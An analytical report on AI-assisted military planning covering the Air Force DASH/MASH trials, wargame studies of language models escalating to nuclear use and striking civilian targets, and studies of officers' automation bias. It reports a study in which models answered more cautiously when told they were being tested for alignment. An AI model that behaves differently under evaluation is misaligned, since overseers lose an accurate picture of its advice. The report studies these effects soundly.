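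In July 2025, DASH-2 gave six company teams and one military team a single task, matching a target with the best available weapon system. The developers watched battle managers do this unaided and built tools based on what they saw. The Air Force then compared crews working alone with crews using the tools. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The software was therefore about 400 times faster per plan.

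Accounts of the plans' quality differ. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". General Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs DASH, said that some of the AI's plans weren't completely viable and that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

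Both accounts can be true, because the crews presumably made mistakes too. But even if the software is as accurate as the crews, it gives the reviewer more bad plans when it writes more plans. The department mentions one case in which 70 per cent of the software's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, ten plans include three bad ones on average, while three plans include about one. If an expert needs two minutes to check each plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the crew needed to write three.

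In DASH-3, held in September, British and Canadian operators worked alongside the Americans, and seven teams of developers again took part. This time the tools had to generate fuller courses of action. For example, a bomber might be able to approach from several directions, and each route would need its own refuelling, reconnaissance, cyber support and suppression of air defences. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force public affairs release, reports that the best tool's plans were 97 per cent viable and tactically valid, and that the software generated plans in under a minute. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options were viable and valid.

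### What the 97 per cent measures

The 97 per cent is the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent describes typical human performance. Choosing the top scorer after the results are known tends to overstate how good it is. If seven tools each got 80 per cent of plans right in the long run, and judges scored 20 plans from each, the top score would average about 91 per cent through luck alone. Luck is very unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points, but comparing the average tool with the average crew would be fairer.

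Henley doesn't say how many plans there were, who judged them or by what criteria. It therefore isn't clear whether the judges knew which plans came from software, or whether they had helped to develop the software.

The human score of 48 per cent is surprisingly low for trained battle managers. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, says the tools considered risk, fuel, routes, time limits and the mix of forces, among other factors. Software is good at checking a plan against many such limits at once, and an officer with 19 minutes may forget a tanker. If this explains most of the gap, the software's advantage is real and is a good reason to run human plans through it too. The crews may instead have been working in an unfamiliar format without their usual aids, in which case the score understates what they can do.

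The developers had only two weeks to build the planning tool, and General Claude expects a longer effort to remove many of the errors. But the conditions also helped the software. The developers could concentrate on one narrow task, and Richards and Arrington note that the software worked from data the vendor had prepared, whereas a headquarters at war gets reports that are late or contradict each other.

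Weather is the most awkward omission. The simulation couldn't fully include it, so the organisers added effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand, a practice called white carding. General Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH-2 was failing to allow for cloud. The high score in DASH-3 therefore doesn't show that the developers had fixed that problem.

Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3, which is encouraging after the invented control measures at Fort Polk. But the cloud error was an omission, which a reviewer looking for false statements could easily miss. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good foundation, so a plan that counts as viable may still need a fair amount of work.

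The most useful figure for a commander would be the quality of plans after officers had reviewed and corrected them. The published figure of 97 per cent describes only what the machine recommended. It doesn't show how many of the bad plans the crews caught, or how many good ones they spoiled.

### Linking the tools together

In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools from the earlier experiments in a larger experiment called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Six company teams and a military team again took part. One tool recommended possible actions against a target, another ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and a third added the support needed to carry it out. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools so that those from different companies could work on the same problem.

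Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, but with the tools could complete five or six in that time. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* also describes a remarkable rise in the quality of plans during the second week, but gives no viability score. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

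A viability score would matter more here than in the earlier tests, because errors can accumulate along the chain. If three tools are each right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 91 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, that falls to about 73 per cent. A later tool might catch some of an earlier one's mistakes, but it might also build a detailed and convincing plan around the wrong weapon.

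In MASH, airmen and Space Force personnel served as "expert evaluators" of such plans, looking for faults in the tools' logic and reporting them to developers sitting directly behind them. This is a sensible way to improve software quickly, but it doesn't suit comparisons between software and people, because the evaluators know whose plan they are judging and have helped to shape it.

The next DASH, which the Air Force announced in September 2026, had better measurement. Software assessed crews in real time, both with and without the companies' tools, and the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement partway through. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports no accuracy figures. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards game theory and ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to those commanders face, but a single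 viability percentage will mean less when experts disagree about which plan is good.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models on decisions of this kind by having them run countries in a simulated crisis. The early results, from models that are now long obsolete, were alarming. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated at the start, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

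*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which developers have also since replaced. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one and notified only the side that had made the choice.

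At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Losing models sometimes reduced their violence, but no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
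|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |

The wins exclude games that a model played against itself. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule had pushed a less extreme choice to the maximum. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

The effect of deadlines matters most for staff work, which is nearly always done to a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so some of the difference may come from the scenarios. Even so, a headquarters that tests a model only on problems without deadlines could overestimate its caution.

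These games are weak evidence about the advice a model would give a real commander. The prompts gave one leader a reputation for unpredictability and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. A model that played such a part well would be aggressive. Every game also had a winner, and no people played the games for comparison.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to staff advice by asking models to recommend one of several courses of action. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered prompts built from 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers, from CSIS and Scale AI, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent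 depending on the model.

Part of the contrast with Payne's 95 per cent comes from how the two studies' results are counted. An average game contained about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include at least one use. The rest of the difference probably comes from the setting, since a model that has been losing to a hostile opponent for ten turns is under more pressure than one answering a single question.

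Newer models therefore look more restrained than the 2024 results suggested, at least when someone asks them once, but they are still inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two planners could ask the same model the same question and get opposite recommendations. Models also chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that real differences in doctrine may explain some of this gap.

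Tests may also make models look more peaceful than they are in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered every model's score and reduced the average from 21 to 7. The chance of success was the most influential factor for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but for only eight with it.

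The sentence may have worked as an instruction to be careful, and Chupilkin doesn't conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. But a defence ministry that openly tests a model's values could approve the model based on more cautious advice than its planners later get.

### Legal risk in choosing targets

A plan can also be militarily effective but unlawful. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how often models chose to strike civilian targets, which the law of war forbids. In each simulation, one model controlled six invented countries in an air war lasting 14 turns, choosing up to three of 30 possible actions for each country per turn. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on purely civilian ones such as hospitals, and five on targets with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges and power stations.

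GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each went through 30 simulations, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Strikes on civilian targets varied much more by model than by region. Llama struck a civilian target at least once in 66.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 16.7 per cent. The average number of civilian strikes per simulation ranged from 0.9 for Gemini to 3.47 for Llama, out of up to 252 actions.

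Drinkall also assigned each strike on a civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks. A strike on a bridge counted as five deaths and a strike on a residential city as 221. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that a short test would have missed.

All three models are now old, so the results probably overstate how often a newer one would choose to strike a hospital. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. A military lawyer would reject a strike on a refugee camp as soon as it appeared in a draft. Dual-use targets are harder for human reviewers. The models chose about 15 to 17 strikes on them per simulation, and an officer can't tell from a target's name whether such a strike is lawful, because that depends on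 the military advantage and the likely harm to civilians.

### What "viable" leaves out

The DASH measure seems closest to the Army's feasibility criterion for a course of action, whether the unit can carry out the plan with the time and resources it has. Feasibility doesn't cover whether the result would justify the losses or serve the commander's purpose. A plan to use the ford at the river crossing could have enough fuel, the right vehicles and perfect timing, and still fail because the enemy had moved a second company there overnight.

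Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" into wargames, even for American forces. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that Niewood wants to use AI to plan for both sides and perhaps to imitate individual commanders. Niewood also warned that adversaries may think differently. If the same model writes the plan and plays the enemy, the simulated enemy may do roughly what is assumed in the plan.

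Plans that rely on an opponent's past behaviour are particularly vulnerable to deception. In one of Payne's games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 kept announcing bigger actions than it took, and predicted a purely conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign that turn. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's bluffs might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. Human officers fall for such tricks too, so the useful question is whether a deceptive enemy fools officers or software more often.

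Whether a plan serves its political purpose is harder still to score. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one of them slowly lost territory. A scorer who counted territory would call that a failure, but a government that mainly wanted to avoid nuclear war might be satisfied with it.

A trial could measure much of this by giving the same problems to staffs working alone, software working alone and staffs using the software. Judges wouldn't know which group had written each plan, and the trial would report the average score for every tool.

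| Question | Method | Result to count |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plan survive the enemy's response? | Experienced officers play the enemy freely, several times per plan | Missions achieved and losses |
| Does it serve the political purpose? | Organisers set and rank the political limits before planning starts | Plans that win the battle but break a limit |
| Does it withstand deception? | Every group receives the same decoys and false reports | Plans that depend on false information |
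| Does human review help? | Organisers plant errors in some drafts | Errors caught, and the time this took |

The trial would need about 150 independent plans per group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 75 per cent. That is far too many for live exercises with whole brigades, but feasible in simulation, with a few live exercises to check the results. The group of staffs using the software matters most, because a commander would normally sign a plan that officers had already reviewed.

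## Do officers defer to AI advice or reject it?

Officers who review an AI-drafted plan improve it only if they correct its errors and keep the parts that are right. Each piece of advice can be right or wrong, and officers can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The officer follows it | Correct use | Automation bias |
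| The officer rejects it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Suppose the logistics officer at the river crossing estimates that the brigade's fuel will last 24 hours, and the software estimates 20. If the software is right and she keeps her own figure, the tanks may stop short of the far bank. If the software is wrong and she adopts its figure, the brigade may halt for fuel it doesn't need while the enemy brings up a second company. Telling her to be more sceptical of the software makes the second mistake less likely but the first more likely, so a study of officers' review has to count both kinds of mistake.

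### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the ship's Aegis air-defence system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards the ship. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship the year before.

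*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the USS Vincennes' shooting down of an Iranian airliner as algorithm aversion, because the crew replaced Aegis's correct output with their own wrong judgement. But the Navy's investigators found that the crew had misread the Aegis data on the airliner's altitude, speed and bearing (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*), which is different from deciding to distrust it. The Pentagon also planned to modify the displays (Los Angeles Times, *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*), which suggests that the interface was part of the problem. An article from the Stanley Center gives the opposite account, in which Aegis made the mistake and the crew trusted it too much. The investigators' finding is better evidence, but an accident report is a poor way to learn how far people trusted a machine.

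US Army Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 deferred too readily to their missile system. They shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and CSET cites criticism that training emphasised rote drills over judgement. In some of the friendly-fire incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a human operator confirmed the wrong target.

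In the first 30 days, the batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so 82 per cent of its alarms would have been wrong. Operators could therefore be wrong to trust an alarm even if they knew that the system rarely misjudged an aircraft.

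John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, argued for caution with its automatic mode in 1992. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. CSET compares the Navy's policy, which favored human judgement, with the Army's, which favored the machine. There was a fatal accident under each. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) points to an earlier cause, the gap between the people who develop military software and the people who use it. In all three explanations, individual psychology is only part of the cause, so teaching officers about bias would fix only part of the problem.

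### Cadets and civilians in the same experiment

In an experiment, unlike an accident, researchers know in advance which advice is wrong. Kahn and colleagues ran one in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. All were taking a compulsory international relations course. About 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit.

The cadets had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did five easier rounds and five harder ones. They had ten or seven seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. The cadet gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then keep or change the answer.

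The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing testing, and they made the advice right or wrong at random. These three variations produced eight conditions. In a ninth, there was no advice and the first answer was final.

The civilians came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published as a journal article in 2024), the study for which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn designed the task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge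 of AI makes people overconfident in it and that more knowledge corrects this. However, their measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the people who switched most often weren't necessarily the worst judges.

For the West Point comparison, the researchers selected the 702 people from that survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
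|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of the same trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Mean switching rate, all advisers | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Mean switching rate, extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
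| Mean switching rate, adviser still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians did. The difference remains after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI, but its cause is much less clear. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the civilians had answered three years before the cadets. The civilians also got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to reject advice.

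Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, who knew far more about AI than the civilians. But in the researchers' own statistical model, neither background in AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who would follow wrong advice. Horowitz also told Defense One that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*). An officer who graduated 15 years ago may not do as well.

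### Did the cadets really reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice much more often than they followed wrong advice, but the numbers behind this look doubtful. The researchers say they analysed the easier rounds in which AI advice contradicted the participant's first answer, and they count 516 such trials. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44 per cent of those rounds, would produce about 519 trials with advice of any kind. Advice that was right or wrong at random would have contradicted a cadet only about half the time, so the count should be closer to 260.

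The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it after the AI confirmed it was counted as rejecting good advice. About half of the advice was right, so the 44.4 per cent of all trials counted as rejecting good advice is nearly 90 per cent of the trials with right advice. That is hard to believe as a measure of distrust, but roughly what one would expect if most cadets already had the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

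Even a real refusal could have been a good decision. Suppose a cadet is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability b, and their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the chance that the adviser is the one who is right is

P = b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)].

The advice in the experiment was right about half the time, so b = 0.5. For a cadet with the average practice score (a = 0.77), P, the chance that the adviser was right when they disagreed, was only 23 per cent, so her best policy was to ignore the adviser. If the adviser had been right 90 per cent of the time, P would have been 73 per cent, and she should usually have switched to the adviser's answer. Participants couldn't work this out because they didn't know the adviser's accuracy. A planning tool that people use is presumably right far more than half the time, and the experiment doesn't show whether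 cadets would learn to rely on a good one.

The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5 per cent of answers, by the paper's mean switching rate) than when testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst made little difference to them, and neither factor made much difference to the civilians. The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the exact rates.

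Preferring a well-tested adviser is a good habit, but it did not help the cadets here because the researchers had made both kinds of adviser equally accurate.

People's attitudes to AI also poorly predicted what they did with its advice. The cadets scored almost the same as the civilians on a general index of trust in AI, although they were more worried about its dangers and less convinced that it was more accurate than people. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked US military personnel what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions and found that technical, operational and oversight considerations all influenced them. This finding is useful for designing a system that officers will agree to use, but it doesn't show how carefully they would read its output.

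### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel considered whether to approve a strike, a more serious decision than identifying an aircraft in a survey. They tended to distrust the targeting system's advice. The researchers, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reconstructed the interface and functions of a real system for two experiments. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether personnel would defer to AI because it seemed objective or prefer human analysts because of doubts about AI's limits and about who answers for its errors.

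In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

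The experiments are good evidence against the claim that military personnel automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's, but they don't rule out that participants trusted both too much. For example, if participants approved 70 per cent of the strikes recommended by analysts and 60 per cent of those recommended by software, when only 30 per cent of each deserved approval, they would be averse to the software but still approve twice as many of its strikes as they should. It may also be reasonable, rather than biased, to want stronger evidence from software before approving a strike that would kill civilians.

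It is also unclear whether the explanations improved the participants' judgement. The abstract in Schneier's post describes explanations as reducing aversion and promoting "more thoughtful evaluations". But the abstract and Shereshevsky report willingness to approve a strike, not the share of correct decisions. Explanations that made people approve good and bad strikes equally often would also have closed the gap. Measuring accuracy would require scenarios with a known right answer, such as a recommendation based on an address that the target had already left.

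A reader's comment under Schneier's post, which cites the paper's figures, adds that the second experiment included explanatory data, in the form of three points of source data for each strike. If the first experiment had none, the finding rests on comparing two experiments, and other differences between them could have contributed. The comment also says that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. A headquarters could therefore change its approval rate by changing the reviewer, even if the software stayed the same.

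Reviewers who are more sceptical of AI can still approve more strikes overall if the system proposes many more targets. In a hypothetical example, Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. Reviewers who approved 80 per cent of the first group would authorise 80 strikes a year. If aversion to the software led them to approve only 40 per cent of its targets, they would still authorise 7,300 a year.

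### Why a long draft is harder to review

Participants in both studies judged one recommendation at a time. A fuel annex contains dozens of statements, most of them right. The officer reviewing it might accept a convoy speed that is too high and then cross out a correct travel time on the same page because it looks too long. Her approval of the annex wouldn't reveal either mistake.

The cadets in the West Point experiment recorded their own answer before they saw any advice, and the researchers reminded them of it before the final choice. A busy staff may lack this protection, because an officer who opens a finished annex has no earlier answer to compare with it. The cadets' 8.3 per cent is therefore not evidence that officers would catch about 92 per cent of the errors in an AI-drafted order.

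Checking the advice also took far less effort than it does in staff work. In the easier rounds, a cadet could verify it by looking at the aircraft again, whereas a logistics officer who doubts a fuel total has to call several battalions. She may think the figure is wrong and still let it through because the order is due in an hour, and neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes that very well.

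The biggest gap in the evidence is about omissions. Kahn and colleagues tested only whether people acted on wrong advice, and they say their design couldn't measure whether people failed to act when the system didn't prompt them. If the software leaves out a ford, for example, the reviewer has no recommendation about it to accept or reject.

Staff officers also review drafts in groups. A colleague may spot an error, or everyone may assume that somebody else has checked. The Army War College wargame, in which a whole team adopted a flawed plan, gives some reason to expect the second outcome. Standing procedures may also call for more trust in a tool than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues regard this as an organisational failure rather than automation bias, and suggest studying it with teams in a laboratory.

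### How good is the evidence for safeguards?

Most recommended safeguards are based on accident reports or users' experience with the tools. CSET, for example, bases its recommendations for user qualification standards and consistent design on past accidents. No published trial seems to have tested any safeguard with officers reviewing AI-drafted orders, so the evidence has to come from simpler tasks.

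Perhaps the strongest case is for having reviewers form their own view before they see the draft. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. A reviewer who has written down her own fuel estimate can at least compare it with the draft. However, every West Point participant who received advice had answered first, so the experiment can't show how much this helped. Answering first could also make people defend a bad answer. The Vincennes crew had a firm view of the approaching aircraft, and correct data on their displays didn't change it.

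Confidence labels clearly affect behaviour, at least among cadets. Whether they improve decisions depends on whether they are accurate, and in the West Point experiment they carried no information about accuracy. A misleading label would presumably have influenced the cadets just as much. The labels described the adviser's testing and training, not its confidence in a particular answer, although Defense One calls them the tool's "own confidence indicators". Such a label applies equally to every sentence of a long draft, so it can't help a reviewer with limited time decide which sentences to check first.

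Explanations have a better record of increasing acceptance than of exposing errors, and the Israeli experiments fit that pattern. In a medical experiment, clinicians who received deliberately biased AI advice diagnosed patients about nine percentage points less accurately than their baseline, even when the advice came with explanations. Romeo and Conti's review likewise found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Linking each statement to the report it came from would probably help a staff more than explanations would. A logistics officer could then check a fuel figure against the battalion's report without relying on the software's reasoning.

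Adversarial questions seem promising because, like independent verification, they make a reviewer examine parts of the plan she might otherwise skip. The brigade at Fort Polk used such questions, but no unit reviewed the same plan without them, so we can't tell how much they helped. If the same model writes both the plan and the questions, the questions may miss the same problems as the plan. An engineer who has seen the ford is more likely to ask whether it will support the heaviest vehicles.

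A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Planting known errors in a reliable tool's drafts might therefore keep reviewers alert, but this is an inference from the review and still needs a trial with staff documents. Reviewers might learn to spot only the kinds of errors that trainers tend to plant, and someone has to remove every planted error they miss before the order goes out. The count of planted errors caught would still be useful.

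There is little reason to think that naming a validator, as the captains at Fort Polk recommend, makes that officer better at finding errors. The Navy had several qualified sailors identifying each Aegis track, and its training manual made clear that they were responsible. After the F-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control post, for failing to stop the engagement. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board's reasoning showed hindsight bias. Naming a validator could still encourage that officer to read a document more carefully, but nobody appears to have measured the effect.

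Officers can't check AI advice if they have too little time, but the nine-country study doesn't establish that protected review time is the safest choice. People switched to AI advice more often in the harder rounds, which combined time pressure with hidden features, so the study can't isolate the effect of time.

The Patriot batteries show how a pause can fail. After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false missile track, the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for a possible engagement. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F-18. According to Hawley, the director either didn't know about the setting or forgot it under pressure. A staff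 could make a similar mistake if its software sent an order to the battalions as soon as the last section marked its annex "reviewed", while the commander still expected to discuss the order.

### The experiment that is missing

A proper test would give serving staff officers complete AI-drafted orders to review, along with the source documents, and they could phone people playing the battalions. Each officer would review one annex in her own speciality and one outside it, because students at the Marine Corps staff college were most eager to use AI in fields they knew less well. The researchers would plant several kinds of items in every order.

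| Planted item | Example | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A phase line that is not in the division's order | Whether officers compare the draft with its sources |
| Wrong calculation | A travel time that is 45 minutes too short | Whether they redo the calculation |
| Missing qualification | An enemy report without the age of the drone footage | Whether they notice what the draft leaves out |
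| Missing option | No mention of the ford | Whether they look for alternatives |
| Right but surprising statement | A correct fuel forecast far below what the officer expects | Whether they reject good advice |

The last kind of item is essential. Without it, an officer who distrusted everything and rewrote the whole annex would get an excellent score.

One group of officers would review the draft as usual, and each of the other groups would use one safeguard. The researchers would tell half of each group that a captain had written the draft and the other half that AI had, although the text would be identical. This would separate the effect of attitudes to AI from that of careless reading. The researchers would record how many errors each officer caught, how many correct statements she wrongly changed and how long she took. Someone playing the commander would then question her about the plan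 to test whether she understood what she had approved.

Detecting a rise from 60 to 75 per cent in the share of errors caught would take about 150 independent observations per group, as in the trial of plans. If each officer reviewed ten planted errors, her results would be correlated, since a careful reader catches more errors of every kind. At an assumed correlation of 0.2, each group would need about 420 observations, or 42 officers. Testing all seven safeguards against an ordinary review would take eight groups and roughly 340 officers, about a sixth of the number in the Israeli experiments. Comparing officers inside and outside their speciality, or adjusting for the number of safeguards tested, would require more officers.

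A test held in a single afternoon would still overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because people who know they are in an experiment expect to find them. Some of the officers should therefore use the tool in their normal coursework for several weeks and receive 40 sound drafts before the one with the planted errors.

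## What companies and governments found when they adopted such tools

No army appears to have run such a test, but governments and companies have given drafting tools to many office workers. Most of these organizations asked the workers how much time they had saved, and few measured what the workers produced. Most of what we know about reviewers who let a serious error through comes from inquiries and news reports.

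### The minutes that staff say they saved

In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 British officials in 12 organisations tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 7,115 of them answered a survey near the end. They estimated that Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day on average, or about 13 working days a year, and 82 per cent did not want to go back to working without it. Respondents chose from ranges of time saved, up to "more than an hour", and the analysts averaged the midpoints. The experiment had no comparison group.

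People who answered the survey were probably keener on Copilot than those who didn't. Among respondents, 39 per cent used it several times a day. At the Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the trial, only about 30 per cent of licence holders used it at all on a typical working day. On the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone who didn't respond saved no time, the average saving would fall from 26 minutes to nine.

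*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) improved on this design by surveying 2,535 staff without licences as well as 1,716 users. After adjusting for differences between the groups, such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. But staff had got licences by volunteering or being nominated, nobody had recorded their working times beforehand, and both groups reported their own times.

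Australia ran a similar trial in the first half of 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency found that participants thought they saved about an hour a day on summaries, first drafts and searches, but lost some of that time to checking and editing. Later programmes elsewhere have also relied on what users report, including Japan's, which gave the government's own tool, Gennai, to about 180,000 civil servants in 2026. UA.News' *In Japan, AI saved civil servants 110 minutes of work per week* reports that 35 per cent of respondents to a survey that August and September said their working time had barely changed.

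| Trial | People with access | Source of the estimate | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 12 organisations, 2024 | 20,000 | 7,115 users | 26 minutes a day |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions, 2024–25 | 3,549 | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day |
| Australia, whole of government, 2024 | About 5,765 | Surveys, interviews and agencies' own evaluations | About an hour a day on three kinds of task |
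| Japan, all ministries, 2026 | About 180,000 | 6,439 survey replies | 110 minutes a week |
| NHS in England, announced in 2026 | More than 30,000 | Not given in the announcement | 43 minutes a day |

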